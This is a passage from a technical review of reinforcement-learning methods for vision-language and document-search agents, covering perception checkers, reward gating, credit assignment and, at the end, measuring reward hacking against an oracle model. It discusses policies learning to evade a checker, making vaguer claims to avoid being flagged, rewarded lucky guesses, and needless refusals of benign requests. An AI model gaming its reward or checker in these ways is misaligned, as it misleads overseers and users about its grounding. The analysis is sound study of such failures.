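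A model can misread even a well-placed crop. In *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore check the reasoning text against the image. Their checker, Perceval, is a vision-language model that receives the image, the question and the policy's response, and returns the exact passages that misdescribe the image. To create its training data, they had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions, mostly about small objects in large pictures, and a stronger model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro mark the errors.

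During GRPO, software finds the flagged passages in the response and changes the advantage of every token in them from A to

A′ = A − α · |A|

With α = 0.1, the value that worked best, a flagged token has an advantage of 0.9 instead of 1 in a successful trajectory and −1.1 instead of −1 in a failed one. Training therefore still makes a false statement more likely when the final answer is right, only 10% less strongly. The penalty disappears when all attempts at a question earn the same reward, because the advantage A is then zero. If five attempts all reach the right answer using invented evidence, Perceval has no effect on the update.

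A heavier penalty (α = 0.3) lowered the 3-billion-parameter policy's score on V*, a test of finding small details in high-resolution images, to 78.5%, compared with 80.1% without any penalty. Min and colleagues suggest this happened because Perceval flags whole phrases, so a heavy penalty also falls on the harmless words in them.

With α = 0.1, accuracy on V* rose from 80.1% to 83.2% for the 3-billion-parameter policy and from 84.3% to 86.4% for the 7-billion-parameter one. V* has only 191 images, so these gains amount to six and four more correct answers, respectively. The benefit for charts is unproven. On ChartQA, the benchmark in the comparison that most resembles document pages, the smaller policy's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 86.5%, while the larger one's fell from 85.2% to 84.4%. The smaller policy's gain is uncertain because a second table gives 85.0% for the same setting.

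Perceval can also work after training. Software cuts the response off just before the first flagged passage and has the policy continue from there. It repeats this until Perceval finds no more errors or the number of rounds reaches a limit. With a limit of 16, the smaller policy reached 89.5% on V*, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 responses. A designer could use a checker only after training, which would give the policy no chance to learn which errors the checker misses.

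### Adding a stronger model's reasoning to the group

Perceval can mark a false statement, but it gives the policy no example of how to get from a correct observation to an answer. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Where to Look* that models often attend to the right part of an image but don't use it in their reasoning. Their method adds one trajectory from a 32-billion-parameter expert model to each GRPO group, alongside seven from the 7-billion-parameter policy. The expert's trajectory counts only if its final answer is right. Within that trajectory, the tokens with the most weight are those to which the expert assigns a much higher probability than the policy does.

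Across four visual mathematics benchmarks and one hallucination benchmark, the average score rose from 57.2 to 58.5 with GRPO and from 56.9 to 59.5 with DAPO. These scores come from the best of seven token-weight settings, which were compared on the same benchmarks, but all seven did better than training without the expert. The token weights seem necessary, because the GRPO version scored 57.0 without them.

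The method never compares the expert's description with the image, so an expert that misreads a diagram but still reaches the right answer passes the filter, just as lucky trajectories pass the filters for a cold start. Some of the improvement may also come simply from getting a training signal out of hard questions, whatever the expert's reasoning contains. If all seven of the policy's attempts fail and the expert succeeds, the expert's trajectory has an advantage of +2.65 and each failed attempt has −0.38, before the token weights are applied. Without the expert, the group would provide no training signal.

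The score on the hallucination benchmark rose from 69.8 to 72.0 with GRPO, which suggests somewhat better use of the image. But Lu and colleagues measure accuracy throughout, and accuracy can't show whether the policy's reasoning came to depend more on the image.

### Making perception a condition

PEARL, proposed by Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, tests perception separately and uses the result to control how much the model learns from its answers. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a checklist for each question, with short questions about the image whose answers a program can verify. For the irrigation question, a checklist might ask what number the table gives for dug wells and what number for shallow tube wells.

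1. The policy answers the checklist five times, without reasoning first.
2. The verifier computes R, the average share of checklist answers that are right.
3. If R is zero, the policy makes no attempt at the main question, and training on the reasoning stops there.
4. Otherwise the policy makes five attempts at the main question, and training multiplies their advantages by R or by 0.5, whichever is smaller.
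5. The checklist answers also serve as a second training objective, with a weight of 0.1.

PEARL's checklist thus serves as both a condition and a bonus, and the condition is loose. With four items on the checklist, one right answer out of twenty is enough to meet this condition, though the update then has only 5% of its usual strength. Once half the answers are right, reading the image better does not strengthen the update further.

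Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, adding the parts of the method one at a time, and averaged its scores over six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic. GRPO alone scored 44.2. Adding training on the checklist raised the average to 45.8, and a better filter for uninformative groups, along with dropping the KL penalty, raised it to 46.7. The gate and the scaling added another 1.2 points, about a third of the total gain, to reach 47.9, but they lowered the score on LogicVista from 54.0 to 51.9.

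The gate may help less without the bonus. The average was 44.8 with zero weight on the checklist objective. If the gate stayed on in that run, as seems likely, making perception a condition does little unless the model is also trained directly on perception. A weight of 1 gave 45.2, so too much training on the checklist also lowered accuracy.

Checks on the facts needed to answer the question were more useful than checks on everything visible. When the researchers derived a longer, more detailed checklist from a full description of each image, the average fell from 47.9 to 45.5.

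PEARL's gate can't single out a lucky guess, because it scales the advantages of all attempts at a question equally. In the electricity example from the first section, four attempts misread the chart and a fifth guesses the right hour. If the policy gets half of the checklist right, the gate halves all five advantages, so the guess gets +1 instead of +2 and the others get −0.25 instead of −0.5. The update is weaker but still reinforces the guess.

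To catch the guess, the verifier has to check the readings in each trajectory. The model could state the values it used and their source page alongside its answer, and receive the answer reward only if those values are right. The attempt that guessed would then score 0 like the others, and the group would provide no training signal, which is better than rewarding the guess. This rule needs gold readings as well as gold answers. It would also reject a correct answer reached by another valid route, such as reading a page that directly states the difference between the two well counts. More groups would have only scores of 0, though how much this matters depends on how the designer combines the rewards.

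### When long reasoning loses touch with the image

A checklist answered at the start can't detect a reading that goes wrong later. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) interrupted three vision-language models mid-reasoning, at commas, full stops and line breaks, and had them answer at once. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning and then levelled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it then fell more than two points from its peak.

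Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one of these models, Vision-R1. Misread images accounted for 55% of them and faulty logic for 33%. In many of the misreadings, the model had given the right answer when it was interrupted earlier. The researchers report that these cases make up 32%, apparently of all wrong answers, since they also say these are most of the misreadings.

That count is generous, as they acknowledge, because a single right answer at any interruption is enough. On a question with four options, three independent random guesses would include the right answer 58% of the time. Answers from successive interruptions of one chain are far from independent, so chance should matter less than that, but some of the "recovered" answers were probably just guesses.

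Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to "visual forgetting". In one example they plot, the share of the model's attention that goes to the image drops almost to nothing as the reasoning gets longer. Attention is only a rough guide to what a model uses, so their intervention is better evidence. They inserted the image again at four places in the reasoning, and accuracy ended about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning.

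Inserting the image repeatedly adds computation to every answer, so they also propose a training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). It places true and false claims about the image at several points along the reasoning chain and prompts the model to judge each one. The reward combines these judgements with the scores for the answer and its format. They report average gains of 2% to 4% over strong baselines. Unlike PEARL's checklist, these checks come after the model has been writing for a while, so they can detect when it has lost track of what it read in the image. They are easier to guess, though, because a model that always agrees gets half of them right if half the claims are true.

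A search agent may be especially prone to this problem because it writes long trajectories over many pages. But it also has a remedy that these models lacked: it can crop a page late in the trajectory, which puts the evidence back into the input shortly before the answer. This could help even if the model could already read everything in the crop. Nobody has measured this effect for document agents, but the possibility is a reason to be careful with penalties for cropping the same region twice.

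### The risk of training convincing text

A possible objection is that rewards for readable reasoning only train the model to write convincing text that its answer doesn't depend on. This would be worse than having no such reward, because users would trust wrong answers more.

The objection applies most clearly to judges that can't see the image, such as StepFun's verifier. A keyword check is even weaker, since the model only has to mention the right things to pass.

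A checker that sees the image is harder to fool, but the evidence that the policy doesn't learn to fool Perceval during training is weak. Min and colleagues plot the share of responses in which Perceval finds an error, which falls at first and then levels off. They take this as a sign that the policy isn't deceiving the checker, because deception would make the share keep falling. But the share would also keep falling if the policy kept getting better at reading images, and it could level off if the policy had learned a few evasions early on. Because the measurement comes from Perceval itself, the curve can't distinguish these cases. A person or a different model would have to check a sample of the passages that Perceval accepted early and late in training.

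Even when the checker is accurate, the policy can avoid being flagged by making fewer specific claims. For example, "The chart shows a clear evening peak" is harder to refute than "generation peaks at 18:00". A drop in flagged passages is therefore an improvement only if the number of specific claims stays about the same.

Style helps a model little when a program computes the reward by comparing short answers with known values, as in PEARL's checklist. Zhang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on checklists alone, using two different datasets. Its average on the six benchmarks rose from 40.1 to 42.4 with one dataset and 42.5 with the other, although this training never included the main questions or scored any prose. Training on the main questions with GRPO gave 43.0 and 43.6. So rewards for perception can teach a model to read images in ways that improve its answers,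 and the objection that they teach only style is wrong as a general claim. It still holds for individual answers, because a reasoning chain may describe the page accurately and play no part in producing the answer.

### Changing the image to see whether the answer changes

One can test whether an answer depends on the evidence by changing the evidence. *VisualNeedle* (2026), a benchmark of searching for details in crowded scenes, includes a test in which the model decides when and where to crop as usual, but the tool returns a black image of the same size. Accuracy drops. It also drops sharply when the tool returns a blurred or pixelated crop, which keeps the rough content but removes the fine detail. Crops of random regions don't reproduce the benefit of real ones. These results show that models use the detail in the crops they request on these scenes.

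*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), however, finds that on many trajectories that used a tool, the returned image did not causally contribute to the answer. The paper distinguishes three routes to an answer: directly from the original image and question, through the content of the returned crop, and from the act of cropping, regardless of what the crop shows. It isolates the second route by intervening on the returned image. *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (2026) cites three earlier studies for a similar finding, that most of the gain from reinforcement learning with visual tools comes from the model's own ability rather than the returned images.

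These results may be compatible. VisualNeedle's details may be too small to see without a crop, while on easier images the model can often read the original but crops anyway. For documents, whether the model needs to crop would then depend on how small the print is at the resolution it receives.

*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) aims to separate gains in unaided reading from gains in tool use. A simple way to do this is to test the model with and without the tool, both before and after training. Suppose training raises accuracy from 55% to 70% with cropping and from 50% to 64% without it. Cropping then adds 6 points after training, compared with 5 before, so 14 points of the 15-point improvement come from better unaided reading and 1 point comes from better use of crops. Reporting only the accuracies with cropping would make the whole improvement look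 like the result of learning to crop.

In the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro and human annotators also judged whether a crop was beneficial, given the image, the crop, the right answer and the model's response. Their judgements can show that a crop contained the relevant information, but not that the model needed the crop, because the judges don't know what the model would have answered without it.

These studies concern crops from an image the model already has. A document agent should also be tested with whole pages blacked out, because blacking out only a crop leaves the shrunken page in the input. Results for trajectories with crops should also be reported separately, because a model that crops as rarely as UniDoc-RL's would show little effect in overall accuracy.

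Editing a page is more informative than blanking it, because a blank page is unlike anything in training and the model may react by searching again or abstaining. In the irrigation example, one could change the count of dug wells from 9.20 to 9.60 million on the page and in any crop of it. A model that reads the table should then answer 0.50 million. If it still answers 0.10 million, it has memorized the figure or found it on another page. Over a few hundred held-out questions, the share of originally correct answers that change to match the edit estimates how often the model relies on the page it cites.

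A designer can also add edited pages to the training set and change the gold answers to match. A model that answers with the original value from memory then earns no reward, so even a plain outcome reward favours reading the page. Lucky guesses can still earn reward. Any changed count also has to agree with the totals and percentages printed around it, or the model may learn to recognise edited pages instead of reading them.

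## Combining the rewards and dividing credit among steps

GRPO needs one number for each trajectory, so a designer who scores the answer, the search, the crops and the format has to combine those scores. VRAG-RL, UniDoc-RL, Doc-V* and MM-Doc-R1 all add them up. A sum is simple, but it lets success on one part make up for failure on another, and it doesn't show which step earned the reward.

### The weights in use

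In VRAG-RL, Wang and colleagues define the total as

R = α · retrieval + β · answer + γ · format, with α + β + γ = 1

The paper usually sets γ to 0 after supervised training, because the model already follows the format, and to 0.1 when that stage is skipped. It doesn't report α or β. UniDoc-RL and Doc-V* both give the answer reward a weight of 0.6 and divide the rest among the other parts. MM-Doc-R1 weights page recall and the answer score equally. For the answer score, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct extracts a short answer from the agent's response, and a rule compares it with the gold answer.

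| System | Answer | Search and evidence | Crops | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRAG-RL | β (not published) | α (not published) | none | 0 or 0.1 |
| UniDoc-RL | 0.6 | 0.1 for search, 0.1 for selection | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Doc-V* | 0.6 | 0.3 | none | 0.1 |
| MM-Doc-R1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |

The weights determine which of two flawed trajectories earns more. Suppose the first gives the right answer without finding a gold page, and the second finds the gold page but misreads it. Doc-V* gives the first 0.7 and the second 0.4. In UniDoc-RL, the first can get 0.8, because the model earns the selection reward for picking the top result of a failed search, while the second gets at most 0.4. In MM-Doc-R1, both get 1. In VRAG-RL, the order depends on the weights, which are unpublished.

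A term's influence also depends on how much its score varies within a group. If half of the attempts are right, the answer term in Doc-V* has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the evidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the evidence term has a standard deviation of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is a tenth of the answer term's even though its weight is half as large.

When all the answers are wrong, the smaller terms determine the advantages, as with the search penalty described earlier. If five UniDoc-RL attempts differ only in their crops, with four overlapping the gold region by 0.5 and the fifth by 0.6, the fifth attempt's reward is only 0.01 higher, but its advantage is +2. A low weight therefore limits a term's influence only in groups where a higher-weighted term also varies.

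### One group under a sum and under a gate

The example below applies Doc-V*'s weights to five attempts at one question. To keep it simple, the evidence score is either 1 or 0. The last two columns show what happens if the answer counts only when the attempt has found the evidence. This is a gate like PEARL's, except that it applies to each attempt separately:

R = 0.6 · answer · evidence + 0.3 · evidence + 0.1 · format

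| Attempt | Reward, sum | Advantage, sum | Reward, gate | Advantage, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right answer, evidence found | 1.0 | +1.51 | 1.0 | +1.86 |
| right answer, no evidence | 0.7 | +0.70 | 0.1 | −0.60 |
| wrong answer, evidence found | 0.4 | −0.11 | 0.4 | +0.22 |
| wrong answer, no evidence | 0.1 | −0.91 | 0.1 | −0.60 |
| invalid format, nothing right | 0 | −1.18 | 0 | −0.88 |

With the summed reward, the mean is 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.372. The second attempt has an advantage of (0.7 − 0.44) / 0.372 = +0.70, so training makes its ungrounded answer more likely. Training also makes the third attempt, which found the right page, slightly less likely.

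An ungrounded right answer scores 0.7, so it has a positive advantage whenever the group's mean reward is below 0.7. If four attempts score 1.0 and one scores 0.7, the ungrounded one has an advantage of −2. Summing the rewards therefore discourages ungrounded answers on questions where the model usually succeeds with evidence, and reinforces them on questions where it usually fails. The hard and medium questions that designers choose for reinforcement learning are more likely to be ones where the model usually fails, at least early in training.

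Changing the weights in a sum can't express the requirement that the answer rest on the evidence, because a right answer adds the same amount whether or not the model found that evidence. If the evidence were worth 0.6 and the answer 0.3, the second and third attempts would swap rewards, and the attempt that misread the page would have an advantage of +0.70, compared with +0.22 under the gate.

### What a gate costs

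The gate is only as reliable as the page labels. If the second attempt read the answer in a summary that the annotators didn't mark, the gate still lowers its advantage from +0.70 to −0.60. The gate treats this attempt the same as the fourth, which found nothing and answered wrongly. If annotators missed the evidence for more than half of the right answers reached without a gold page, the gate penalizes more good attempts than guesses.

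As a compromise, a partial gate can let a right answer without a gold page keep half of its answer reward. The second attempt then scores 0.4 and has an advantage of +0.06, so training reinforces it only slightly. This setting makes sense when the designer can't tell whether such answers are guesses. In this group, the advantage turns negative when the answer keeps less than about 46% of its reward, but this threshold varies between groups.

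A judge model could settle the disputed cases. Zheng and colleagues already used a gate with this kind of exception to filter Doc-V*'s supervised examples, but their reinforcement learning reward has neither the gate nor the exception. A designer could add both with moderate extra computation by calling the judge only for right answers without a gold page, which make up one in five attempts in the example.

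Liang and colleagues also combine requirements when they filter complete searches for DocPilot. They keep a trajectory only if the answer is correct, the actions are valid and the evidence supports the answer, and they remove redundant trajectories. A strict filter is easier to use in supervised training, where researchers can discard a rejected example and collect another. In reinforcement learning, a rejected attempt stays in the group and affects the advantages of the other attempts.

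The gate can also give every attempt in a group the same reward, which leaves no training signal. If the model finds a gold page in 20% of its attempts, about a third of groups of five contain no attempt that found one. The gate then blocks the answer reward for every attempt in those groups, so if they all follow the format, their rewards are identical. On unanswerable questions, there is no gold page to find, so the gate has to stay open or the model can never earn the reward for abstaining.

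An agent can also find a gold page without using it. Doc-V*'s searches returned nearly all the gold pages on SlideVQA, so a gate that only checks whether the agent opened a gold page would rarely block a guess there. If the gate instead checks the list of pages the agent calls relevant, the agent can pass by listing every page it opened. Multiplying the answer reward by the full evidence score is stricter, because that score falls when the list contains irrelevant pages. None of these gates tests whether the answer depends on what the page shows.

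### One score for every step

Even a well-chosen total reward gives every step in a trajectory the same credit. If the irrigation trajectory has an advantage of +1.51, so does every token the model wrote in it, including those in the query that returned only a useless map. When the model searches well but misreads the page, the trajectory's negative advantage makes the good query less likely too.

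The gate doesn't solve this problem. In the electricity example, it changes the lucky guess's advantage from +2 to −2, but it also gives the four attempts that misread the chart an advantage of +0.5 each. Training then correctly encourages finding the chart, but also encourages writing the wrong hour.

GRPO can still learn which steps help, because useful steps occur more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, but this takes many attempts. Suppose a certain way of phrasing a query raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60%. After 200 attempts with that phrasing and 200 without it, the difference is only about twice its standard error. Wang and colleagues trained VRAG-RL for one pass over the questions, with five attempts at each. Doc-V* used three passes with eight attempts per question in each pass, or 24 in total. Models therefore have to learn what makes a step useful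 by generalizing across questions.

The length of a trajectory can also affect how much credit each token gets. VRAG-RL averages the update over the tokens the model wrote in each trajectory, so a token in a failed attempt of 600 tokens is penalized half as much as one in an equally bad attempt of 300 tokens. The formula printed for Doc-V* adds up the tokens without dividing by their number, so every token gets the full advantage and long trajectories have more influence on the update.

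UniDoc-RL aims to solve the credit problem with what Wang and colleagues call dense rewards, which score the search, selection, crop, format and answer separately. But the published formula adds the five scores before GRPO computes the advantage. Suppose one attempt searches perfectly but crops the wrong region, and another crops perfectly but fails at the search. If everything else is right, both score 0.9, and every step in both attempts gets the same credit. The dense rewards help GRPO distinguish attempts that have the same answer, but not identify which steps in an attempt were good.

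A designer could instead apply each score to the step that earned it. VRAG-RL's retrieval reward already divides among searches. If the first search finds nothing and the second finds the only gold page, the first adds 0 to the score and the second adds 0.63. The training code could use these amounts to compute a separate advantage for each search and apply it only to the tokens of that search's query.

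Crediting each step only with its own reward would undervalue steps that prepare for later ones. In the stomach-acid question, if annotators marked only the page with the bioavailability figures, the search that identifies the unnamed drug gets no reward, although the next search depends on it. The usual remedy is to credit each step with its own reward plus all later ones. But then the useless map search in the irrigation example also gets credit for the success that followed.

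Distinguishing these cases requires knowing how likely the model was to succeed before and after each step. Running several continuations from each point gives an estimate. For a trajectory with three intermediate points, five continuations from each would add 15 partial attempts, each with its own searches and page images.

### Comparing trajectories with similar ones

In MM-Doc-R1, Lin and colleagues use Similarity-based Policy Optimization (SPO), which needs less computation. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average for the original question. Once two attempts have run different searches and read different pages, they are in different situations, so that average is a poor baseline for their later steps. SPO instead computes the baseline by giving more weight to the attempts most similar to the one being scored.

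1. For each question, the policy produces N trajectories, and each gets a reward R₁, …, R_N.
2. BGE-M3, a text-embedding model that stays fixed during training, turns each trajectory into a vector.
3. The procedure computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between every pair of vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way.
4. It divides by the total so that the weights for each trajectory add up to 1: wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / Σₖ sᵢₖ.
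5. The advantage is the trajectory's reward minus the weighted average:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Rⱼ

The weighted average includes the trajectory itself, with similarity 1. If all similarities are equal, every weight is 1/N and the baseline is the ordinary group mean. The paper's formula for GRPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, so, as printed, the two methods differ only in the baseline.

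The next table shows an invented group of four attempts, scored with MM-Doc-R1's reward of recall plus correctness. The first two attempts read the same page, and the last two search the same wrong chapter. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair and 0.5 between attempts from different pairs.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage, group mean | Advantage, SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| finds the page and answers correctly | 2 | +1.25 | +1.00 |
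| finds the page and misreads it | 1 | +0.25 | +0.03 |
| searches the wrong chapter | 0 | −0.75 | −0.52 |
| searches the wrong chapter | 0 | −0.75 | −0.52 |

With the group mean as the baseline, the attempt that misread the page has a positive advantage because it did better than the attempts that never found the page. SPO compares it mainly with the attempt that read the same page correctly, so its advantage almost disappears. But SPO also penalizes the attempts that searched the wrong chapter less, because it compares each of them mainly with another failure. If the similarity between the two pairs were zero, neither wrong-chapter attempt would be penalized, and the group would provide no signal about where to search. Training with SPO thus relies more on differences between similar attempts and less on the choice of where to search.

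SPO still gives each trajectory a single advantage, so the useful and useless steps within it get the same credit. Its similarity measure also covers the whole trajectory, including what the model wrote after the attempts diverged. Attempts that make the same mistake are therefore more similar to each other, which reduces the penalty for common mistakes.

The method may change the advantages only slightly in practice, because all attempts concern the same question and document and their texts are probably very similar. If the similarities in the example were 0.95 within pairs and 0.8 between them, the misreading would have an advantage of +0.18, compared with +0.25 under the group mean. Lin and colleagues don't report the similarities they observed.

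The GRPO and SPO models were trained on questions from LongDocURL with the same settings except for the advantage. Both were tested on the 1,082 questions in MMLongBench-Doc, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Training | Overall | Evidence on one page | Evidence on several pages | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 37.7 | 37.1 | 18.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 39.9 | 44.5 | 22.5 | 58.7 |
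| Qwen3-4B | SPO | 46.0 | 50.5 | 27.5 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 45.7 | 47.3 | 27.5 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 44.7 | 48.5 | 30.2 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | SPO | 49.7 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 68.2 |

SPO scored 6.1 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 5.0 points higher with the larger one. Lin and colleagues' training plot for the larger model also shows SPO's reward rising faster and more steadily. SPO's advantage is encouraging because it appears at both sizes. But each overall score has a standard error of about 1.5 points from the choice of questions alone, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so the one-point drop under GRPO could easily be chance.

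The gains only partly fit this explanation. If the problem is that attempts diverge over many turns, SPO should help most on questions that need several pages, but it helped least on those. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it beat GRPO by 1.0 point on multi-page questions, 7.5 points on one-page questions and 7.7 on unanswerable ones. With the smaller model, the gains were 5.0, 6.0 and 9.3 points, respectively. So a large part of SPO's advantage comes from losing less of the ability to abstain, which the paper doesn't specifically explain.

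### What VRAG-RL's reward added

Wang and colleagues tested VRAG-RL's main parts separately on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives overall accuracy on SlideVQA, ViDoSeek and MMLongBench-Doc.

| Reward | Search only | Search and cropping |
|---|---|---|
| without the retrieval-aware reward | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| with the retrieval-aware reward | 54.9 | 57.1 |

The new reward added 7.7 points without cropping and 7.8 with it. Cropping added 2.1 points with the ordinary reward and 2.2 with the new one. The two effects seem to be independent, and the reward's is larger. But the paper doesn't describe the ordinary reward in the first row in detail. If that reward compared answers by a text rule, as Search-R1 does, some of the gain may come from switching to a judge model.

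Cropping and the retrieval-aware reward account for only about half of VRAG-RL's lead over the Search-R1 recipe. When Wang and colleagues reran that recipe on page images with the same 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 37.4%. VRAG-RL without either scored 47.2%, 9.8 points more. As with the smaller model, this gap probably comes from the supervised training that the rerun skipped.

The VRAG-RL paper gives the rerun's score as 34.7% in the text and 37.4% in the table, so VRAG-RL's lead is either 22.4 or 19.7 points. The claimed improvement of over 20% holds for this model only if the score is 34.7%. UniDoc-RL's paper also gives 37.4%, but that figure was probably copied from VRAG-RL's table, since all its scores for the earlier systems match the table. Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs for VRAG-RL.

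### Where UniDoc-RL's lead came from

UniDoc-RL scored 71.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 74.8% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 53.5% and 57.1% for VRAG-RL. Wang and colleagues attribute this lead to the selection and crop actions, with the dense rewards helping the stages improve together. Their ablations on the smaller model suggest that these parts explain about a quarter of the lead.

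| Version | Overall accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| VRAG-RL | 53.5 | |
| UniDoc-RL without selection or cropping | 66.6 | 13.1 |
| with both actions, rewarding only the answer and format | 69.9 | 3.3 |
| with all five rewards | 71.0 | 1.1 |

Adding the rewards for search, selection and crops one at a time gave 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 points, for a total of 1.1 of the 17.5 points. The actions and rewards together raised accuracy from 66.6% to 71.0%. The split of this 4.4-point gain is approximate, because the paper doesn't specify which rewards the version without the two actions kept.

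The training data and the teacher are the more likely sources of the remaining 13.1 points. Selection and cropping can't explain them, since that version of UniDoc-RL had neither, while VRAG-RL could crop. The starting model can't either, because both systems used Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. UniDoc-RL had a newer teacher than VRAG-RL and drew on five datasets, though most of the supervised examples came from SlideVQA, which also supplies much of the test.

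Several other differences could have contributed. UniDoc-RL used a 72-billion-parameter judge for its answer reward, while VRAG-RL's judge had 7 billion parameters. UniDoc-RL also allowed prompts of up to 40,000 tokens in reinforcement learning, compared with 8,192 for VRAG-RL, which leaves room for more page images. Because the VRAG-RL scores were probably copied, the two systems may also have been tested with different search engines and judges. Some of the 13.1 points may therefore come from differences in how accuracy was measured.

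The paper gives no accuracy for UniDoc-RL after supervised training alone, so we can't separate the effect of the examples from that of reinforcement learning. In Doc-V*, supervised training brought most of the gain on SlideVQA, which suggests that the examples matter a great deal. DocPilot's 4-billion-parameter model, trained without reinforcement learning, reached 59.1% on MMLongBench-Doc, compared with 49.7% for MM-Doc-R1. The two started from different models, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but it does show that a small model with good actions and examples can perform well without it.

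In MM-Doc-R1, the search loop and its tools also account for more of the lead over earlier methods than training does. According to the results table, the untrained 8-billion-parameter system scored 45.7%, 6.4 points above the best earlier method, and training with SPO added another 4 points, bringing the score to 49.7%. The paper's text gives the untrained system's lead as 10.4 points, but in the table that is the lead of the SPO-trained model. When Lin and colleagues removed the vision-language reader from the untrained system, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, nearly as much as SPO added. Removing the text of the pages it read lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, and removing the table of contents lowered it by 1.4.

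The effect of similar step rewards ranges from 1.1 points in UniDoc-RL to as much as 7.8 in VRAG-RL. UniDoc-RL isolates this effect better, because its version without step rewards kept the answer reward, but its choice of training questions left the model less to learn from a search reward.

Neither paper reports repeated runs, so the smaller differences could also be due to chance. If accuracy had a standard deviation of one point across runs that differ only in random seed, a difference of 1.1 points would need about seven runs of each version to reach twice its standard error. A difference of 7.8 points would be well above that threshold even with one run of each.

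## Detecting reward hacking during training

The comparisons in the previous section measure a model's accuracy only after training. A higher score can mean either that the model reads pages better or that it has learned which answers the verifier accepts. To tell these apart during training, a designer needs to compare the training reward with an oracle's scores.

### Measuring hacking against an oracle

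Yao and colleagues propose several such comparisons. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mostly on safety questions. Each question pairs an image with a request, and the model must help if the request is benign and refuse if it is risky. Some experiments use questions about charts instead. Every run starts from a supervised model, which serves as the baseline.

For the safety questions, they designed three rewards that use increasing amounts of information:

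1. The outcome-only reward uses the label "benign" or "risky" and checks whether the response contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot".
2. The answer-aware reward also gives credit for words that the response shares with a reference answer.
3. The evidence-aware reward adds credit for naming things that a larger model had listed as visible in the image. It subtracts points for content words that appear in neither that list nor the reference answer.

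The oracle is Qwen3-VL-235B, which receives the image, the request, the label and the reference answer. It marks each response as hacking or not. It also scores the supervised model's response and the trained model's response to the same question from 0 to 10. The study's main measures are:

- The hacking rate is the share of the trained model's responses that the oracle marks as hacking.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share, but only among responses that the training reward scores higher than the supervised model's response to the same question.
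- The reward-oracle gap is the trained model's oracle score minus the supervised model's, averaged over all questions. A negative value means that training made the responses worse. Despite the name, the training reward isn't in the formula, so a designer has to plot it separately.

Suppose the oracle marks 30 of 100 responses as hacking, so the hacking rate is 30%. The training reward rose on 40 of the 100 questions, and 16 of those 40 responses are hacked, so the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%. Of the other 60 responses, 14 (23%) are hacked. Hacking is more common where the reward rose, which suggests that the reward favours it.

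### Hacking rates by reward and model size

The table gives hacking rates in percent on 320 test questions with clear labels.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| evidence-aware, checked by keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less, and so did models whose reward took the reference answer into account, but neither alone prevented hacking. Under the outcome-only reward, the oracle scored 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses below those of the supervised model. Under the answer-aware reward, the average score rose slightly at every size, but between 26% and 42% of individual responses got worse. Adding images with ambiguous labels raised the hacking rate by 3 to 9 points in every reported comparison.

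Yao and colleagues attribute much of the hacking under the outcome-only reward to needless refusals. But on clearly labelled images, refusing a benign request scores lower than answering it. An answer earns 1.5 points, while a refusal loses 1.5. The penalty of 0.01 per word can't close that 3-point gap because responses are limited to 256 tokens. The model may still have learned to refuse on risky images and then refused benign requests too, since it uses the same parameters for all questions.

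The length penalty could also explain some of the hacking. If all eight attempts at a benign question answer it, they all get the same 1.5 points, and their rewards differ mainly because of the length penalty. GRPO then reinforces the shortest answer, favoring a vague six-word reply over a useful paragraph. The oracle is instructed to count generic answers as hacking. The answer-aware reward has the same length penalty but offsets it with credit for words from the reference answer, which may be part of why it does better.

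The 4.7-fold growth of the format-only chart reward in the first section is hard to interpret because the ratio depends on where the reward scale starts. A reward that rises from 0.2 to 0.94 grows 4.7-fold. Adding 1 to every reward makes no difference to GRPO, but the reward then rises from 1.2 to 1.94, which is only 1.6-fold growth. The paper doesn't define this reward, so readers can't check the scale.

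### Does checking visual evidence backfire?

Yao and colleagues conclude that a reward for visual evidence helps only if its verifier is reliable. With keyword checks as the verifier, adding the reward raised the smallest model's hacking rate on safety questions from 25.5% to 27.7%. With Qwen3-VL-235B as the verifier, adding it lowered the rate on chart questions from 10.0% to 8.5%.

This comparison changes both the task and the verifier, so it can't show which of them reversed the effect. The chart verifier is also the same model as the oracle, so training optimized the policy against the model that later judged it. The lower rate could therefore reflect better grounding or a better fit to that model's scoring. A clean test would use the same questions with both verifiers and have people, or a model from another family, judge the results.

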